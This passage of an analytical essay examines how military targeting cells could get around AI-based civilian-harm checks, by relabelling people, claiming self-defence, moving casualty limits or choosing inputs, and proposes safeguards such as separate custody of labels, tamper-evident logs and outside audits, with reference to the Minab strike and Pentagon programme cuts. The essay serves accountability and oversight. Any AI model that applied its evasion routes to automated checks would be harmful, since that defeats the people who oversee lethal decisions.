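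None of this happens if somebody relabels the people in the house. The governor detects no violation, so the advisor lists nothing and notifies nobody. The record contains an approval and the name of an operator who accepted responsibility for a mission that apparently broke no rules. That operator may not have known about the change, and the person who made it may not appear in the record.

The design covers some changes to the rules. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and to whoever translates them into code. They also want operators to accept in writing any change made to the legal constraints after the operators were trained. An officer who widened the coded definition of a combatant could therefore be named as responsible for the change. But these provisions would not cover a false label for one man, because the label is data and the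 rule that uses it stays the same.

Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor in two scenarios, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user, and it displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. They had not yet tested whether it made people follow the law more closely. People who click through many boxes a day might stop reading them.

Michael Walzer, the political philosopher whose work they draw on, gives another reason to prefer an override. He contrasts breaking the laws of war in the face of an imminent catastrophe with slowly eroding them because the cause seems urgent. He writes that when a leader openly overrides people's rights, those rights "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden". An officer who signs for four civilian deaths admits that those civilians had a claim not to be killed. An officer who relabels them as fighters instead denies on the record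 that they had this claim.

### What a commander should have known

International law judges commanders by what they could have known before the attack. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out the standard in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, who used the available information sensibly, would have expected excessive civilian casualties.

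This protects officers who do careful work and turn out to be wrong, since the court must ignore what anyone learned afterwards. But a commander's sincere belief is not always an excuse. In one of the shellings, half the victims were soldiers, and the judges still found that the attackers must have expected excessive civilian harm.

The Pentagon's revised law of war manual takes a similar approach, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary on West Point's Articles of War blog. The manual lets people attack despite "some doubt" about a target if they decide in good faith based on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

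Much then depends on what "available" means. Another Articles of War commentary, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, says the attacker must consider everything relevant and "reasonably available", not only the information the officer already has. Under the narrower reading, the easiest way to stay within the law would be to avoid gathering more information. Boothby (2026), a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal services, also rejects the narrower reading in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*. He wants investigators to ask which sources the planners did not consider, and why not. He points out that the strike came on the first day of a war that followed a long build-up, so the planners had time to look.

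According to a legal text quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We own the Minab strike* (2026), attackers who cannot use a drone may not "close their mind to other options that are practically possible", such as sending troops to look. What is feasible also depends on rank, since a sergeant may have no way to get another drone while a general can reassign one. For that reason, commentators cited by Lawfare think the duty to gather information can reach the highest levels of command.

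Deliberate ignorance means suspecting that you would find something unwelcome if you looked, and choosing not to look. For example, an officer might suspect that children sleep in a house and decide not to ask for the night video. Several legal standards can apply, and they require different states of mind. The table combines the standards in Galić with Orenstein's analysis of Minab.

| Finding | What it requires | Is deliberate ignorance enough? |
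|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty to verify | The attackers failed to take feasible steps to check the target | Yes |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it | Yes |
| Attacking civilians, under Galić | Intent or recklessness | Probably |
| Disproportionate attack, under Galić | Knowledge of the circumstances that made excessive deaths likely | It depends on what the officer already knew |
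| Attacking civilian objects, under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Intent and knowledge | Doubtful |

The more serious findings require an officer to have known more, so an officer can benefit from not looking. In the hypothetical case of the house where nine civilians sleep, a cell that filmed all nine at dawn and submitted only the noon video knew how many people it was likely to kill. A cell that never sent a drone has still breached the duty to verify, but it can say it had no idea, and a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove a war crime.

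Orenstein thinks the errors behind the Minab strike fall short of a war crime on the known facts, and that dereliction of duty is the more realistic charge. One reason is the lack of evidence that commanders "consciously disregarded" a specific warning. CNN reported that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which could count as evidence of disregard. But a general warning about old files is weaker evidence than a note that this building was a school. The 2019 note about the building's changes apparently never reached the commanders.

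In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn proposes requiring a minimum amount of information before a judgement can count as reasonable, which would address part of the problem. He borrows the idea from the American constitutional law of searches. Under such a rule, a commander who pleaded ignorance would be admitting that the judgement was unreasonable. The minimum is hard to set because soldiers under fire will have less information than staff who spend months on a list of fixed targets.

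Sometimes a military fails to check its results even though no particular person decided not to look. *Mistakes in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes American errors as the predictable result of a system that does little to learn from them. Criminal law is poorly suited to such failures because it needs a defendant who knew something. The duty to verify fits better. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* argues that when a force uses AI to help choose targets, this duty includes ensuring that the system is accurate and reliable. On that view, an army that relied on a forecast for thousands of strikes and rarely compared it with the results would be in breach, even if every officer entered honest figures.

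### What a veto can hold fixed

Sceptics think no software could reduce these judgements to fixed rules, even if operators entered everything honestly. Sparrow argues that telling a combatant from a civilian depends on context, and often on politics. The number of civilian deaths that an attack can justify depends on what it would achieve, what else might achieve it, and whether there will be another chance. He concludes that a computer would need human-level general intelligence to make such judgements.

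Sparrow's 2016 argument about software's reasoning is dated because software now reasons far better, but the argument about judgement still holds. If competent commanders can look at the same facts and disagree about whether six deaths are excessive, even a cleverer program will give an answer that some of them would dispute, rather than the one right answer. The people who choose or instruct the program will influence that answer.

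A fixed casualty limit does not account for what a strike would achieve. A veto with a limit of five civilian deaths would block a strike that kills six civilians to stop a missile aimed at a crowded city. Commanders would have good reasons to change the limit in such cases, but if a force got used to these changes, it would find it harder to spot one made for a bad reason.

A veto can still be useful despite the sceptics' argument, because it has an easier job than the autonomous weapons Sparrow had in mind. An autonomous weapon has to be right about a target before it fires, while a veto can refuse because something is missing and leave the decision about the target to people. Sparrow also accepts that machines can identify tanks, warships and aircraft much more reliably than insurgents. A cell can argue that a man who unloads a truck is a fighter, but would struggle to argue that a ferry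 is a frigate if the veto had its own radar data.

If a house is full of people, the veto could block a strike until someone has recently watched the building, or until a named officer has signed for a changed label. Neither condition requires the software to identify who is a fighter.

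## Safeguards for definitions, thresholds and data

A rule that someone must have watched the house, or signed for a changed label, protects nobody if the targeting cell can confirm its own compliance. A safeguard against circumvention has to put some of the information the check relies on outside the cell's control, or show the cell's changes to someone with no stake in the strike. No armed force has published a test of such safeguards in a working machine veto, so the remedies for each route of circumvention are proposals. The evidence of what institutions have done comes from human procedures and, at US Central Command, from partly automated targeting.

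### Labels and limits

A force could let a cell propose a person's label but not enter it. For the two men who unloaded a truck, the cell would send its evidence to an intelligence office under a different commander, which would decide whether to change "civilian" to "fighter". Two people would have to approve the change, a requirement that Arkin's governor applies only to the laws of war. They should come from different units, because two officers in the same cell probably want the same strike.

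The software would also record every change in a log that nobody can edit without detection. A common method is to give each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that deleting or altering an entry breaks all the later codes. For the truck case, the log might show a refusal at 2:00, two new labels at 2:50 and an approval at 3:00. An inspector could search a year of strikes for that sequence in minutes.

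Running the forecast twice, once with the old labels and once with the new, would help. For the commander's house, the approving officer would see 13 expected civilian deaths under the old labels and seven under the new. The strike would still be within a limit of ten, but the officer could not later deny knowing that this was only because somebody had relabelled six men.

Casualty limits need a different rule, since commanders have good reasons to change them. A headquarters above the requesting unit could control the limit, and the software could apply a new limit only to requests that arrive after the change. A general facing a new rocket campaign could then raise the limit at once for every unit, but would have to sign an override to approve a strike the software had already refused.

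The same headquarters could control the confidence threshold. Whenever it lowers the threshold, somebody should check a random sample of the newly added names, because a sample of the whole list would hide the errors among them.

Separate custody adds little protection if the intelligence office accepts 99% of proposed labels within a few seconds, because the office is barely checking them. An inspector could at least calculate that percentage from the log.

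### Strikes labelled self-defence

Running the check on self-defence strikes too would guard against false self-defence labels, and soldiers under fire would not have to wait for it. The software could calculate and store a forecast in the background while the strike goes ahead. It would interrupt with a warning only for something like a site on the no-strike list, and one officer could dismiss the warning with a single recorded action. Such a warning would have reached the people who called in the bomber at the Tabqa Dam.

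Reviewers would then compare the forecast, the claimed threat and the drone video within a few days. The label would still save the cell time, but the expected deaths would now be recorded. Because Talon Anvil reportedly turned its cameras away, the system should save video automatically and send any strike with a gap in the footage for review.

### Data the cell cannot edit

The check could take drone footage and satellite images straight from the archive, so that a targeting cell could not select only the inputs that favor a strike. The cell could add comments but could not replace or leave out any footage or images. Each figure would carry its source and date. If nobody had watched a house, the software would treat its occupancy as unknown instead of assuming it was empty.

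Moving data to another agency prevents tampering but not neglect. In the Minab school strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency held the wrong label, and Defense One (2026) criticises Central Command for apparently failing to validate the label against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Labels should therefore expire. If "military" lapsed to "unverified" after 90 days, the check would refuse the target until somebody had looked at a recent image. Reviewing 10,000 fixed targets for half an hour each would take 5,000 hours a quarter, or about ten full-time analysts.

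American doctrine includes target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. This step is optional, according to The Decoder, and it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the Iran campaign. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Software could make vetting mandatory by rejecting any planned target that has no vetting record.

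### What many strikes show together

Suppose a unit carries out 60 strikes in January and labels 12 (20%) as self-defence. In June it again carries out 60 strikes but labels 48 (80%) as self-defence. Allied troops report about 40 firefights in each month. Self-defence strikes have risen from about three to about twelve for every ten firefights, while planned strikes have fallen from 48 to 12.

A reviewer who read the 48 June files one at a time might accept them all, because each describes an armed man and a threat to allied troops. Read together, the files suggest that the unit has moved 36 strikes a month from one label to the other.

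The percentage alone could mislead. If the unit had carried out 12 self-defence strikes and only three planned ones in June, the share would also be 80%, with no increase in self-defence claims. Even a rise from 12 to 48 could be legitimate if the enemy had brought up artillery that threatened allied troops without causing firefights. An inspector could test that explanation by looking at how long the unit had watched each target before striking, and whether the check had already refused the same target as a planned strike. If the check had already refused 15 of the 48 targets, artillery would be a poor explanation, and the inspector should watch the videos.

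Talon Anvil's task force reportedly reached a similar share by late 2018. A monthly tally could have prompted questions about the practice in early 2017, when it reportedly began.

Investigators outside the force need to check the software's forecasts against their own counts of civilian deaths. Suppose the software forecast an average of two civilian deaths per strike over 50 strikes, and independent investigators counted an average of nine. A single strike that kills nine people instead of two may be bad luck, perhaps because relatives were visiting. But honest errors should go in both directions, because some houses will hold fewer people than expected. If 45 of the 50 strikes killed more civilians than forecast, luck would not plausibly explain the difference. If the limit were five civilian deaths per strike, the software would have approved strikes that killed, on average, almost twice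 that many.

The average can mislead here too. If 49 strikes killed two civilians each and one killed 352, the average would also be nine, although 49 of the forecasts were exactly right. More commonly, the sample is skewed because outside groups tend to hear about the strikes in which civilians died. If the 50 strikes came from a total of 250, and the other 200 killed no civilians, then at the same average forecast of two deaths per strike, the force would have forecast 500 deaths against an actual 450, which is slightly too high. Investigators should therefore pick the strikes at random before anyone knows the results.

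A real gap can also have several causes, but the details can help narrow them down. If most of the unforecast dead are men whom the force recorded as fighters, the labels are suspect. Two Israeli counts of dead militants, one with names and one without, differed by a factor of almost two. If whole families are missing from the forecasts, the occupancy data are probably wrong. If forecasts cluster just below the limit, and the cluster moves when the limit changes, cells are probably adjusting their entries, as the bank's loan officers did.

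Just Security recommends feeding counts made after strikes back into the forecasting formula so that it improves with use. No treaty clearly requires reviews after strikes, though many states regard them as good practice. The counts have to come from outside the unit, or the unit's own labels will shape the formula.

The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths from the American campaign in Yemen in 2025, while Airwars tracked reports of at least 224. KLKN-TV's *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026) reports that the official review used American intelligence, imagery and open sources, and found that three strikes had "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Much of the difference may therefore come from strikes that the review did not include, rather than from different counts at the same site. The forecasts are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether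 anyone expected these deaths. Comparing forecast deaths with actual deaths requires an inspector with access to the forecasts and a count that the force did not make.

### The Pentagon's plan and its dismantling

The Pentagon started to build some of these safeguards under its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. A year earlier, an American missile in Kabul had killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. ProPublica traces the plan to that strike and to a New York Times investigation of American air strikes.

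The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated all of them. Several would have helped prevent circumvention. Red teams, which challenge a plan's assumptions, would question whether the force had identified a target correctly. A new database would record civilian harm in a standard format, which anyone comparing forecasts with results would need.

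Another action was to standardise the words staff use for levels of certainty. If an analyst writes "probable" to mean 60% and a strike cell reads it as 90%, the confidence threshold loosens even though nobody changed a setting. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work on this might not meet the plan's intent, and that the regional commands still needed common standards for positive identification.

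Staffing went better at first, and by October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions, according to the Stimson Center (2024). In February 2025 the inspector general judged seven of the objectives mostly complete and four partly complete. But the programme was already behind schedule before the new administration made changes to it. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff disputed several of these criticisms.

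That February, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or shrinking the plan's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised the commands. The Daily Herald reported that, according to three defence officials, the aim was to let commanders focus on "lethality". In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre.

Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision on the programme by April 2026, but it had already broken down. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. None of the 11 objectives was fully in place by the deadline.

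Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* says Congress still provided $11.6 million for the 2026 budget year, about a sixth of the $72.8 million the Pentagon once estimated the plan would need. The Pentagon's 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated money.

The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reported in July 2026 that the centre had shrunk from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Officials said the department prevented the remaining staff from investigating major incidents such as the Minab strike. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran.

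Cooper also told senators that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, according to Just Security. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the reports, and that only the one about Minab matched an American strike. He may have been right about many of them, since Israel was also bombing Iran, but a weekend is little time to assess that many reports.

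The centre has built a prototype AI assistant by loading civilian-harm data into AskSage, the Army's AI platform. The assistant helps staff analyse the civilian surroundings of an operation, and in an Army exercise it cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%. That could be very useful to a team of one, and several Army units have asked for the assistant. But the published figure does not measure accuracy, and the Army has stopped funding the database that could have shown how often such assessments were wrong.

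Airwars found that the Netherlands was the only country under review to have made tangible progress, having set up a public system for reporting harm and opened investigations into allegations.

### Central Command after Minab

After the school strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World, whose account draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more open-source intelligence and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

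These changes might well have caught the error in Minab, because the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. They are less useful against deliberate circumvention. The command has not published the details, so the answers in this table are inferences from the reported changes.

| Route | Would the new checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| Relabelling people | Rarely. The changes mainly concern buildings, and public sources seldom show whether a particular man is a fighter. |
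| Relabelling the strike or the place | Partly. A home listed as a command post might stand out, but the stronger reviews cover planned targets, so a false claim of self-defence would probably pass. |
| Moving the threshold | No. A higher casualty limit does not conflict with any of the intelligence. |
| Choosing the inputs | Often, if Maven can read a newer or fuller source than the one the cell supplied. |

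Even a correct warning may not stop a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not itself remove targets, and it cannot correct the official databases. A flagged school would therefore stay on the list until a person took it off. The new checks give honest analysts better advice, but a cell that wanted the strike could presumably explain the flag away. Requiring a named officer to record why the flag was wrong would bring the system closer to a machine veto.

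### What Congress has considered

Members of Congress have asked mostly about AI's role and the cuts. In March 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. In May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Ten Democratic lawmakers made a similar complaint in July.

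The Just Security article, by a member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, recommends that Congress use the 2027 defence bills to fund specific civilian-harm posts and put a responsible official in every operational command. It also suggests that the Pentagon move its civilian-protection centre from the Army, which has asked to close it, to the Joint Staff. These steps would restore people who could question a label or a forecast, but would not give them the power to block a change.

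Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes a House version of the 2027 defence bill that would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and the choice of weapons. The wide scope is useful because circumvention often happens in the systems that feed a check rather than in the check itself. Hudson considers the bill only a start and proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system in similar missions, start an independent review and require the government to explain publicly what the system had done. He compares the rule to software companies' practice of halting new features once a service has failed too often.

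A stop rule has a clear advantage over a check before the strike because it can use evidence from hospitals and relatives, which does not depend on the cell's labels. But if the Pentagon decides whether that evidence is credible, it could classify the dead as fighters and avoid the suspension. Suspending Maven might also leave bad data in use. The label in Minab came from an old database, and planners who lost Maven for a month could keep using that database by hand. A better rule would suspend every target that relied on the same source.

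Legislators could also ask the department how often cells change a label after a refusal, and what share of strikes the cells class as self-defence. The department could answer both with totals that reveal little about any operation.

### The case against heavier controls

Critics of the Pentagon's plan said that American forces already built the laws of war into their planning, and that extra review made them less effective in battle, according to an article carried by Newswav. Suppose, for example, that a rocket launcher drives away eight minutes after firing, but a second approval for the strike takes ten. The launcher survives and may fire at a city again that night. If it is shelling the force's own soldiers, the delay exposes them to more fire.

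This is a strong argument against making every strike pass every check, but it is much weaker when applied to planned strikes on fixed targets. A naval base that has been on a list for years will not move during a ten-minute delay. Most of the proposed controls also take little of the cell's time at the moment of a strike, since software can write a log or store a forecast in the background, and analysts can count the dead afterwards.

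Removing controls can also endanger a force's own side, because checks on target identification protect allies as well as civilians. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that cutting the civilian-harm programme increased the risk to American personnel and their missions, and that striking misidentified targets wastes munitions. In September 2016, an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly troops, according to Shabibi's investigation of strikes there.

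Some missed chances to strike may matter less than they seem to at the time. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein argues that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The United States struck about 13,000 targets in Iran in roughly the first month and was still fighting nine months later. This weakens the assumption that every delayed strike brings defeat closer, though it doesn't prove that fewer or slower strikes would have worked better.

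Heavy controls can cause the evasion they are meant to prevent. If a planned strike needs six hours of review and a self-defence strike needs none, every extra hour gives a strike cell more reason to claim self-defence. Similarly, analysts who see false alarms all day learn to dismiss warnings. A force would probably do better with a modest check on every strike than with a very strict check on only the strikes that cells choose to submit.

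### When the same leadership holds both keys

Two officers from different units can restrain each other only while their common superior wants them to. If that superior wants a looser definition, both can approve it in good faith or under orders, and the log will record a properly authorised change.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme shows how officials can weaken checks without breaking into a system. The policy chief told the inspector general that the department's civilian-harm centre and policy needed to reflect the current leadership's priorities. His office also refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. The inspectors are not fully outside the hierarchy either, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general, and Just Security notes doubts about his successor's political independence.

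An outside inspection can also be too narrow in scope. The DoD Inspector General is examining whether forces followed the six-phase targeting cycle in Southern Command's area, including in the Caribbean boat strikes. A finding that staff completed every phase would not show whether the people on the boats were lawful targets.

The Minab investigation ran into the same difficulty, because the command under investigation controlled what happened to the independent investigator's findings. The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of his report in April 2026, according to lawmakers cited by CNN in Egypt Independent. Central Command, which had carried out the strike, then held on to the report. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not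 ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an incident.

Putting a custodian outside the armed forces would help. Congress wrote the civilian protection centre into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it without a vote. But after the centre had lost 31 of its 40 people, the Pentagon's policy chief argued that the department was obeying the law because the centre still had full-time staff. Legislators could close that gap by setting a minimum staff and budget and requiring notice whenever the Pentagon changes a casualty limit or the definition of a fighter. They could also give an independent body direct access to the log.

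Such a law needs majority support to pass and funding every year afterwards. If the president, the Pentagon and most of Congress all prefer the looser rule, no arrangement of keys inside the government will keep the stricter one in place. Courts might still intervene. One ordered ICE to return to its earlier detention standards, but only almost three years after the agency changed its software.
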